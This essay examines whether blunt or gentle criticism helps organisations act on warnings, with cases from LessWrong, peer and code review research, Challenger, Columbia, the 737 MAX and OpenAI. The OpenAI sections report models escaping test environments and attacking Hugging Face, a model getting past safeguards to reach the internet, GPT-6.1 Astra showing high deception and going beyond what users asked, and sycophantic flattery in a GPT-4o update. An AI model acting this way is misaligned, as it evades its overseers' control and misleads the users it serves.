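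Vaniver, a board member of the organisation that runs LessWrong, answered Davis by citing the Royal Society, the scientific society founded in seventeenth-century London. He said its members cared about manners partly because they wanted people to keep supplying data and coming to meetings. He acknowledged that the society may also have succeeded because it had more geniuses or more money, so the example can't show how much the manners helped.

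### Counting posts instead of complaints

Neither Habryka nor Davis compared the number or quality of posts before and after the ban. Anyone with some programming skill could start on this, because LessWrong allows automated searches of its posts. Davis used one to check whether the moderators had hidden other posts like Sting's. Comparing totals alone wouldn't be enough, because interest in AI also affects how much people post.

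A better study would follow individual authors. It could measure how much they posted in the six months after a long argument with Achmiz, and compare that to how much similar authors posted after an equally long argument with someone else. It should also count the corrections authors made to their posts. If authors posted more after the ban but corrected fewer mistakes, both sides would have been partly right.

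*Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) analysed 57 million comments on the user pages of 8.5 million editors, in six languages, and found that editors who received toxic comments were less active. This doesn't prove that the comments caused the decline, because an editor in a bitter dispute may have other reasons to leave. The finding also may not apply to Achmiz's comments, which were much milder than an ordinary insult.

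Nobody in the dispute seems to have surveyed how many people are afraid to post on LessWrong, and good figures also seem to be missing for the EA Forum, the main forum of effective altruism. A survey posted on either forum would miss many of the people who matter most to this question, because they no longer visit.

This only partly applies to AI laboratories. An engineer whose job is to write evaluation reports can't stop writing them because a reviewer is unpleasant. But the engineer can choose when to share a draft, and someone who dreads the comments may wait until the report is nearly finished and changing the conclusion takes a lot of work.

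### Unprofessional peer reviews

Academic authors face a similar choice after a bad review, and many safety researchers publish in academic venues. *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM* (Silbiger and Stubler, 2019) reports a survey of 1,106 people in 46 countries who had submitted papers in STEM fields. Silbiger and Stubler defined a comment as unprofessional if it was cruel, attacked the author, relied on personal opinion instead of evidence or lacked constructive criticism. They told respondents that a review could be frank and even harsh without being unprofessional.

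Of the respondents, 58% had received an unprofessional review, and 70% of those had received more than one. Men and women, white or not, were about equally likely to have had one, but they reported different effects. Silbiger and Stubler asked how far the reviews had made people doubt their scientific ability, on a scale from 1 to 5. The estimated chance of answering "not at all" was:

| Group | Chance of reporting no self-doubt |
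|---|---|
| White men | 40% |
| Men of colour | 30% |
| Women and non-binary people of colour | 23% |
| White women and white non-binary people | 20% |

White men were also the most likely to say that the reviews hadn't reduced how much they published. Women and non-binary people of colour were the most likely to report a serious delay to their careers, with an estimated 20% chance of doing so. If these reports are accurate, contempt changes who keeps contributing even when reviewers direct it at everyone equally.

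The survey relied on people's own impressions rather than a count of their papers. *Quantifying professionalism in peer review* describes the sample as self-selecting. People who had received an insulting review were probably more likely to answer, which would make the 58% figure too high. People who had left science were probably less likely to answer, which would hide the worst effects. The survey also didn't ask whether the unprofessional reviews had found any real mistakes.

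### Destructive comments on code

Gunawardena, Devine and colleagues (2022), in *Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion*, used an experiment. They asked 93 software developers and students to imagine receiving comments on two pieces of code, one constructive and one destructive, and varied at random which piece got which. The comments came from real projects. A destructive one was "This is seriously obtuse", while a constructive one explained that a particular check was unnecessary. Participants then rated their agreement with three statements, from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement:

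| Statement | Constructive | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback would help me improve the code | 1.34 | −0.47 |
| The feedback is valid | 1.41 | 0.43 |
| The feedback is appropriate | 1.35 | −1.25 |

On average, people thought the destructive comments were somewhat valid, but inappropriate and unhelpful. Because the comments were vague as well as rude, the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from that of content. "This is seriously obtuse" would be little help to a programmer even if the reviewer had put it kindly. The invented hostile message about crashed runs gave exact figures, so people might have rated it much more helpful.

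Women found the destructive comments less appropriate than men did, and said they would be less motivated to keep working with the reviewer. Many participants said they didn't mind inconsiderate feedback if it improved the code, but women were much less likely to say so. A team could therefore be losing women even if all its men sincerely say they like rough reviews.

Evidence from elsewhere is less consistent. Gunawardena and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Robert Baron in which destructive criticism harmed women's performance more than men's at looking up prices but not at proofreading, which is much closer to checking an evaluation.

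Nearly a quarter of the participants said they had received inconsiderate criticism of their code in the past year. Researchers have studied "pushback" at Google, which *Using research to make code review more equitable* (Murphy-Hill, 2022) defines as apparently needless personal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill and Cheng, 2022) found that how often people faced pushback on their code depended on their gender, race and age, and estimated that these effects took up more than 1,000 extra hours of Google engineers' time a day.

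That figure measures wasted time, and Gunawardena and colleagues measured opinions, so neither result shows whether harsh reviewers catch more bugs. The University of Auckland, where most of Gunawardena's team worked, has since offered a student project on how destructive criticism affects code quality.

### A trial of better reviews

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on the wording of criticism, run at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive private advice from an AI system. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could suggest making vague comments more specific or using politer wording, or point out that the paper already answered a question the reviewer had asked. Reviewers could ignore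 the advice.

Of the reviewers who received advice, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews that incorporated most of the advice, so this is weak evidence about the average review.

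The advice moved some of the work from the author to the critic. One reviewer had asked only how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After the system flagged that the paper already reported a result for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset instead. On LessWrong, similar advice could have turned "Hm." into an objection before Hoffman saw it.

The advice didn't save authors time overall. Their replies were 6% longer when their reviewer had been in the group chosen for advice, presumably because the reviews gave them more to answer. Those reviewers also wrote slightly longer responses to the authors, so the advice doesn't seem to have discouraged them from taking part. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in the advice group and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

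The trial provides much more evidence about vagueness than about contempt, because the great majority of the advice to reviewers was to be more specific. Thakkar and colleagues also didn't measure whether the revised reviews caught more errors. A future conference could test that by asking some authors to submit papers with known mistakes and counting how many of those mistakes the reviewers find.

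## Whether a different tone would have saved ignored warnings

A conference can plant mistakes in papers and count how many the reviewers find, but nobody can rerun a disaster to test whether a more polite warning would have prevented it. The closest substitute is the record of what people wrote beforehand and how their managers replied, which investigators often publish. These records can help show which of the four steps failed: noticing the fault, speaking up, heeding the warning or fixing the problem. A different tone might have helped if a manager misread or resented the warning, but probably not if the manager understood it and overruled it.

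### Challenger

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. On 31 July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that a joint failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order - loss of human life". He called the company's position on the joints "mistakenly accepted" and asked for a full-time team with the authority to solve the problem. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, published the memo in its 1986 report.

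Boisjoly's memo was blunt without being hostile, and it persuaded Thiokol to set up a task force on the seals, which Lund announced in August. But on 1 October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, opened a memo with "HELP!" and wrote that the task force was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". The shuttle kept flying with the same joints. Error correction failed mainly at the repair stage, because the task force didn't get the support it needed.

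Thiokol's engineers had a second chance on the evening of 27 January 1986, when forecasters predicted freezing temperatures for the next morning's launch. In a teleconference, they recommended that NASA not launch below 53 °F, the seal temperature on the coldest earlier flight. According to testimony, Lawrence Mulloy of NASA asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" His colleague George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it.

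Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the damage from earlier flights, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint. Both testified that they stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

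The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its mind, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Incentives explain this better than tone does, because the engineers' advice at the meeting was unmistakable and nobody seems to have complained about how they gave it.

The engineers used strong language but had weaker evidence. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". The flights they discussed included one with damage at 53 °F and another at 75 °F, which made temperature look fairly unimportant. The commission also counted the flights without damage, and found that only 4 of the 21 launches in air of 61 °F or warmer had damaged seals, whereas every colder launch did. That comparison might have done more to persuade NASA than any change in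 wording, although it is much easier to think of after the accident.

NASA's tone toward Thiokol may have mattered. "Appalled" is a strong word for a customer to use to a supplier, and Thiokol reversed its advice within the hour. The commission also found that the NASA officials who made the final launch decision didn't know Thiokol had first advised against it, so a better-worded objection would not have reached them either.

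### Columbia

Of these cases, Columbia best supports the argument for blunt criticism. During the shuttle's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers couldn't tell how bad the damage was, so they wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported three separate requests for images, all unsuccessful.

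Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, made one of them. On 21 January he told a manager in his own engineering department by email that, without better pictures, the answers could range from acceptable to "horrible". He also asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" This is somewhat mitigated speech, since he stated a serious concern but made the request sound like a favour.

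The next day Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who needed the pictures. She found nobody with an official requirement for them and ended the effort to get them. The investigators wrote that managers thought the pictures were something the engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed, because Rocha's request came through the engineering department.

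When Rocha learned that there would be no pictures, he wrote a much blunter email. He called the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and reminded readers of NASA's posters telling staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it, and later told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

Ham would have learned from the unsent email that a lead engineer thought the crew's lives could be at stake, which nobody had told her plainly. That might have changed her mind. But the engineers needed the pictures to show that the damage was serious, and they could not get the pictures without showing that first. Ham already doubted that foam could do dangerous damage. On 21 January she had said of the strike that "there is not much we can do about it". The investigators later judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis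 would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early.

On 24 January a manager summarised the engineers' analysis for Ham's team but left out most of their uncertainty. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The warning failed partly because Rocha kept his strongest version to himself and partly because managers discounted the version he sent. A blunter first email could have helped with both problems, but only if he had also sent it to someone who could order the pictures.

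### Boeing

Boeing staff wrote some of the harshest criticism in any of these cases, but they wrote it to one another. In January 2020, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, Boeing gave Congress more than a hundred pages of internal messages. In one from 2017, an employee wrote that the plane was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". Another employee said they wouldn't put their family on a MAX whose pilots had trained on the simulator.

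Many of these messages concerned simulators and training, not the flight-control software at the centre of the crashes. Some of the people involved were also helping to persuade regulators that pilots didn't need simulator training for the MAX, so "ignored whistleblowers" is too favourable a description of them. As warnings, the messages failed at the second step, because a manager can't learn what to fix from a joke about clowns, even if it wins a colleague's sympathy.

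The MCAS software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. A Boeing engineer asked politely about this critical fault in a 2015 email, described in the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 2020 report on the MAX: "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". (AOA is the angle of attack, roughly how far the nose points above the oncoming air.) Boeing kept the single sensor because its own hazard analysis allowed it. The engineer may not yet have believed a blunter version, such as "One broken sensor can make the plane dive, and we need a second." A stronger tone also wouldn't have corrected Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the failure.

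Boeing also received at least one blunt warning. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that built the MAX, told the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". He recommended stopping the production line because tired workers were making mistakes. The two men met, but production continued. Pierson says he told the executive that the military stops work for safety problems, and the executive replied that the military isn't a profit-making organisation. If so, the executive understood the warning and knew that stopping production would cost money. Boeing says Pierson's concerns had nothing to do with the crashes, and the investigations did focus mainly on MCAS.

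The committee also published results from a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who certified planes on the regulator's behalf. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures suggest that fear kept some criticism private, though they don't show what the people who wrote the scornful messages feared.

### The OpenAI security emails

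In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman carried by Business Standard. The executives told them that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other organisations.

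The reporters saw the emails but paraphrased them, so the tone is unknown. The executives' reply was about the release date, and apparently they neither asked what the employees meant nor objected to how they had said it. That suggests they understood the concern but cared more about the schedule, which fits the view that incentives matter more than tone. They may still have misjudged the danger if the warning was worded mildly. "Monitoring is inadequate" sounds like an ordinary complaint about process, whereas "a model could attack another company and we wouldn't notice" is much harder to put off. The paraphrases don't show which of these the emails resembled.

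凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) gives a longer account of the same story in Chinese. In it, the two employees say that staff had raised concerns about testing for months and that the company had either ignored them or acted too slowly each time. Persistence doesn't seem to have kept the warning from being ignored. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and had slowed some of its AI development. None of his reported remarks disputed the emails.

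Later events showed that the employees' emails had identified a real weakness. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. A review then found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time. But these findings don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

According to the same account, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI at first questioned their methods, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote scornfully in a shared Slack channel about how far they had gone to prove their point. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Hacktron had nothing to fear from Stuckey and could carry on, but an employee who had read the same remark might have decided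 against reporting the next problem.

### The update that felt slightly off

OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were talking to, had a much vaguer warning. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's post-mortem, describes what happened before the launch:

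1. The automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good.
2. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
3. Some expert testers, who try each model by hand, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
4. The company had to choose between the positive results and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that it was behaving badly and began withdrawing it on Monday. The company called the launch "the wrong call". According to the post-mortem, the testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

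On this account, a blunter warning might well have helped. "It feels slightly off" gives an executive little to weigh against good test results. A tester could instead have written, "This version praises terrible ideas. Here are ten transcripts, and we shouldn't release it." Most of the extra force would have come from the transcripts, but someone who thinks of the problem as "slightly off" is unlikely to collect them.

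Employees remember a more specific warning. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former staff for the New York Times. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found the new version off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In its decision, OpenAI gave more weight to measures of how much people liked and used the chatbot.

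The two accounts suggest different remedies. If nobody named the problem, the testers needed to be more explicit. If Model Behavior had a channel devoted to it, its members had probably been explicit among themselves, and the people deciding either received a weaker version of the message or gave it too little weight. The official account may accurately describe what testers wrote on their forms but omit what they wrote to each other.

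OpenAI's remedies would help in either case, because they would give a vague warning more weight without requiring testers to word it better. The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy.

The immediate fix was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to its March version, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, soon included among the updates he called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept that version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. By then everyone had heard users across the internet complain bluntly about the sycophancy.

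### One memo and two audiences

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo on the company's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments and others from stealing its secrets. He shared the memo with a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, and said they mostly found it helpful.

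A few weeks later, after a major security incident, Aschenbrenner sent the memo to a couple of board members. He said that within days, leaders made it clear they were unhappy with him. Human resources gave him an official warning, and the HR representative told him that it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage and that the memo was "unconstructive". OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, "because of the security memo".

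OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson said in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), another New York Times story, that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI told employees that it had fired him for leaking. The alleged leak was a document on preparing for advanced AI that he had shared with three outside researchers. He says that sharing such ideas was normal at the time and that he had removed the sensitive parts.

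If Aschenbrenner is right about the memo, people called it helpful when it went to colleagues and unconstructive when it went to the board, though the text apparently stayed the same. That would make who received it a better explanation for the reaction than how it was worded. The comparison isn't clean, because the incident had raised the stakes and different people were judging the memo. Aschenbrenner also conceded that he "probably wasn't at [his] most diplomatic" and that he had raised security repeatedly and may have been annoying about it. A gentler manner might have made leaders less angry, but they would still have had to answer the board's questions.

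Those questions suggest that the memo had some effect. Aschenbrenner said that the board had apparently hassled the leadership about security. Unlike the other warnings, his was not followed by a known disaster, so it's harder to say whether the company ignored it or judged the risk differently. The clearest harm was to Aschenbrenner, who also turned down almost a million dollars in equity rather than sign an agreement restricting what he could say.

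### Warnings that got through

Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw to OpenAI in September 2026. It exposed all of a user's private ChatGPT conversations to an attacker who had already broken into the user's device. 凤凰网 reports that his team submitted the flaw through OpenAI's official programme and that nothing happened. Wardle then contacted Stuckey, the security chief who had scorned Hacktron, and friends at OpenAI. They replied promptly and got the report to the right engineers, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

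Wardle reported the same flaw both times, and nothing suggests his second message was ruder or kinder than his first. The second time, he reached people who knew him and could act. This is both encouraging and worrying for an organisation, because the warning worked but a stranger with the same information might still have been waiting.

OpenAI also appears to have heeded a warning that was much more expensive to act on. On 28 September 2026, the day before the story about the security emails came out, it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for. 凤凰网 attributes the decision to researchers' safety concerns.

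Nobody has published what those researchers wrote, so we can't tell from the Astra case which tone works. They had two advantages over the GPT-4o testers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, so the researchers could cite more than an impression. OpenAI had also just paused the training of its most advanced models after several incidents, which made another dangerous release much more damaging for its executives. OpenAI might have responded differently to the same concerns in the spring.

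Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an older dispute at OpenAI, which staff carried on through memos and Slack in 2020. It concerned Replika, an early business customer whose app used OpenAI's technology to provide chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

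Krueger's side may have won the argument, or the companies may have separated for other reasons. Losing one customer would also have been much cheaper than delaying a flagship model. The ban didn't last, since OpenAI decided in 2025 to allow erotic conversations for adults.

### Missing records

Disasters like Challenger make every earlier warning look obvious in hindsight. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, told NASA that it couldn't assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. NASA launched anyway, and the ice had nothing to do with the accident. Few people remember Rockwell's warning, though before the launch it may have looked about as serious as Boisjoly's. The Rogers Commission called Rockwell's position ambiguous, so if the ice had caused the accident, the warning would now be a standard example of the dangers of mitigated speech.

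Studying only ignored warnings also says little about which tone works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give 80 soft warnings and 20 blunt ones about real faults:

| | Soft warnings ignored | Blunt warnings ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Tone makes no difference, and managers heed half of each | 40 | 10 |
| Bluntness helps, and managers heed 80% of blunt warnings and half of soft ones | 40 | 4 |

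Bluntness works very well in the second row, but an investigator who finds four ignored blunt memos might still conclude that it doesn't work. To tell the rows apart, the investigator would need to know how many warnings of each kind managers received and how many they heeded. Organisations rarely keep such records, because a warning that prevents an accident leaves little to investigate. Blunt warnings may also be over-represented in accounts of disasters, since writers are more likely to quote "loss of human life" than a hesitant question.

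The AI cases are also harder to assess. The official inquiries into the shuttle accidents and the MAX could demand documents and question witnesses, but most of what is known about the OpenAI cases comes from the company or from people in dispute with it, and both have reasons to slant their accounts. An employee whose warning came true may remember it as clearer than it was, and a company would rather admit that it underrated a vague feeling than that it overruled a specific objection.

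Such accounts can differ widely, as they did after OpenAI fired three safety staff in autumn 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The company did not connect the firings to the Hugging Face investigation, which two of them had worked on. One of those two, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job.

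Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that until the firings, staff could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They feared that their former colleagues were now afraid to. Their account of the company's past is more favourable than the one the two employees gave the New York Times, but the accounts are compatible, since staff may have been free to object and still found that their objections didn't change the schedule.

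### The cases compared

The judgements in the last column are only as good as the records behind them.

| Warning | Tone and channel | Reply | Where the chain broke | Would another tone have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly's 1985 memo | Blunt, to a vice-president | A task force without enough support | Fixing | Probably not |
| Challenger teleconference | Blunt but hard to quantify, to managers and the customer | "Appalled", then a reversal by management | Heeding | Probably not, though better evidence might have |
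| Columbia images | Softened, through the engineering department | No official requirement, so no pictures | Speaking and heeding | Quite possibly, if sent to the right person |
| Boeing's private messages | Contemptuous, between colleagues | None from management | Speaking | Only if someone had also sent them to a manager |
| Boeing sensor question | Neutral question by email | The single sensor stayed | Heeding | Perhaps, but the safety analysis supported the design |
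| Pierson's email | Blunt, to the head of the programme | A meeting, and production continued | Heeding | Probably not, and the link to the crashes is disputed |
| OpenAI security emails | Unknown, to top executives | Tests had to stay on schedule | Heeding | Unknown, but the reply suggests not |
| GPT-4o update | Vague in OpenAI's account, more specific in employees' | Launched because users liked it | Speaking or heeding, then fixing | Possibly, with examples attached |
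| Aschenbrenner's memo | Strongly worded, to leaders and then the board | "Helpful", then an HR warning | Unclear, since the board did ask questions | It might have softened the reaction |
| Wardle's report | Unknown, first to an official programme and then to contacts | Silence, then a prompt fix | It didn't, after a delay | Nothing suggests that tone mattered |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown, with poor test scores | OpenAI cancelled the release | It didn't | Unknown |
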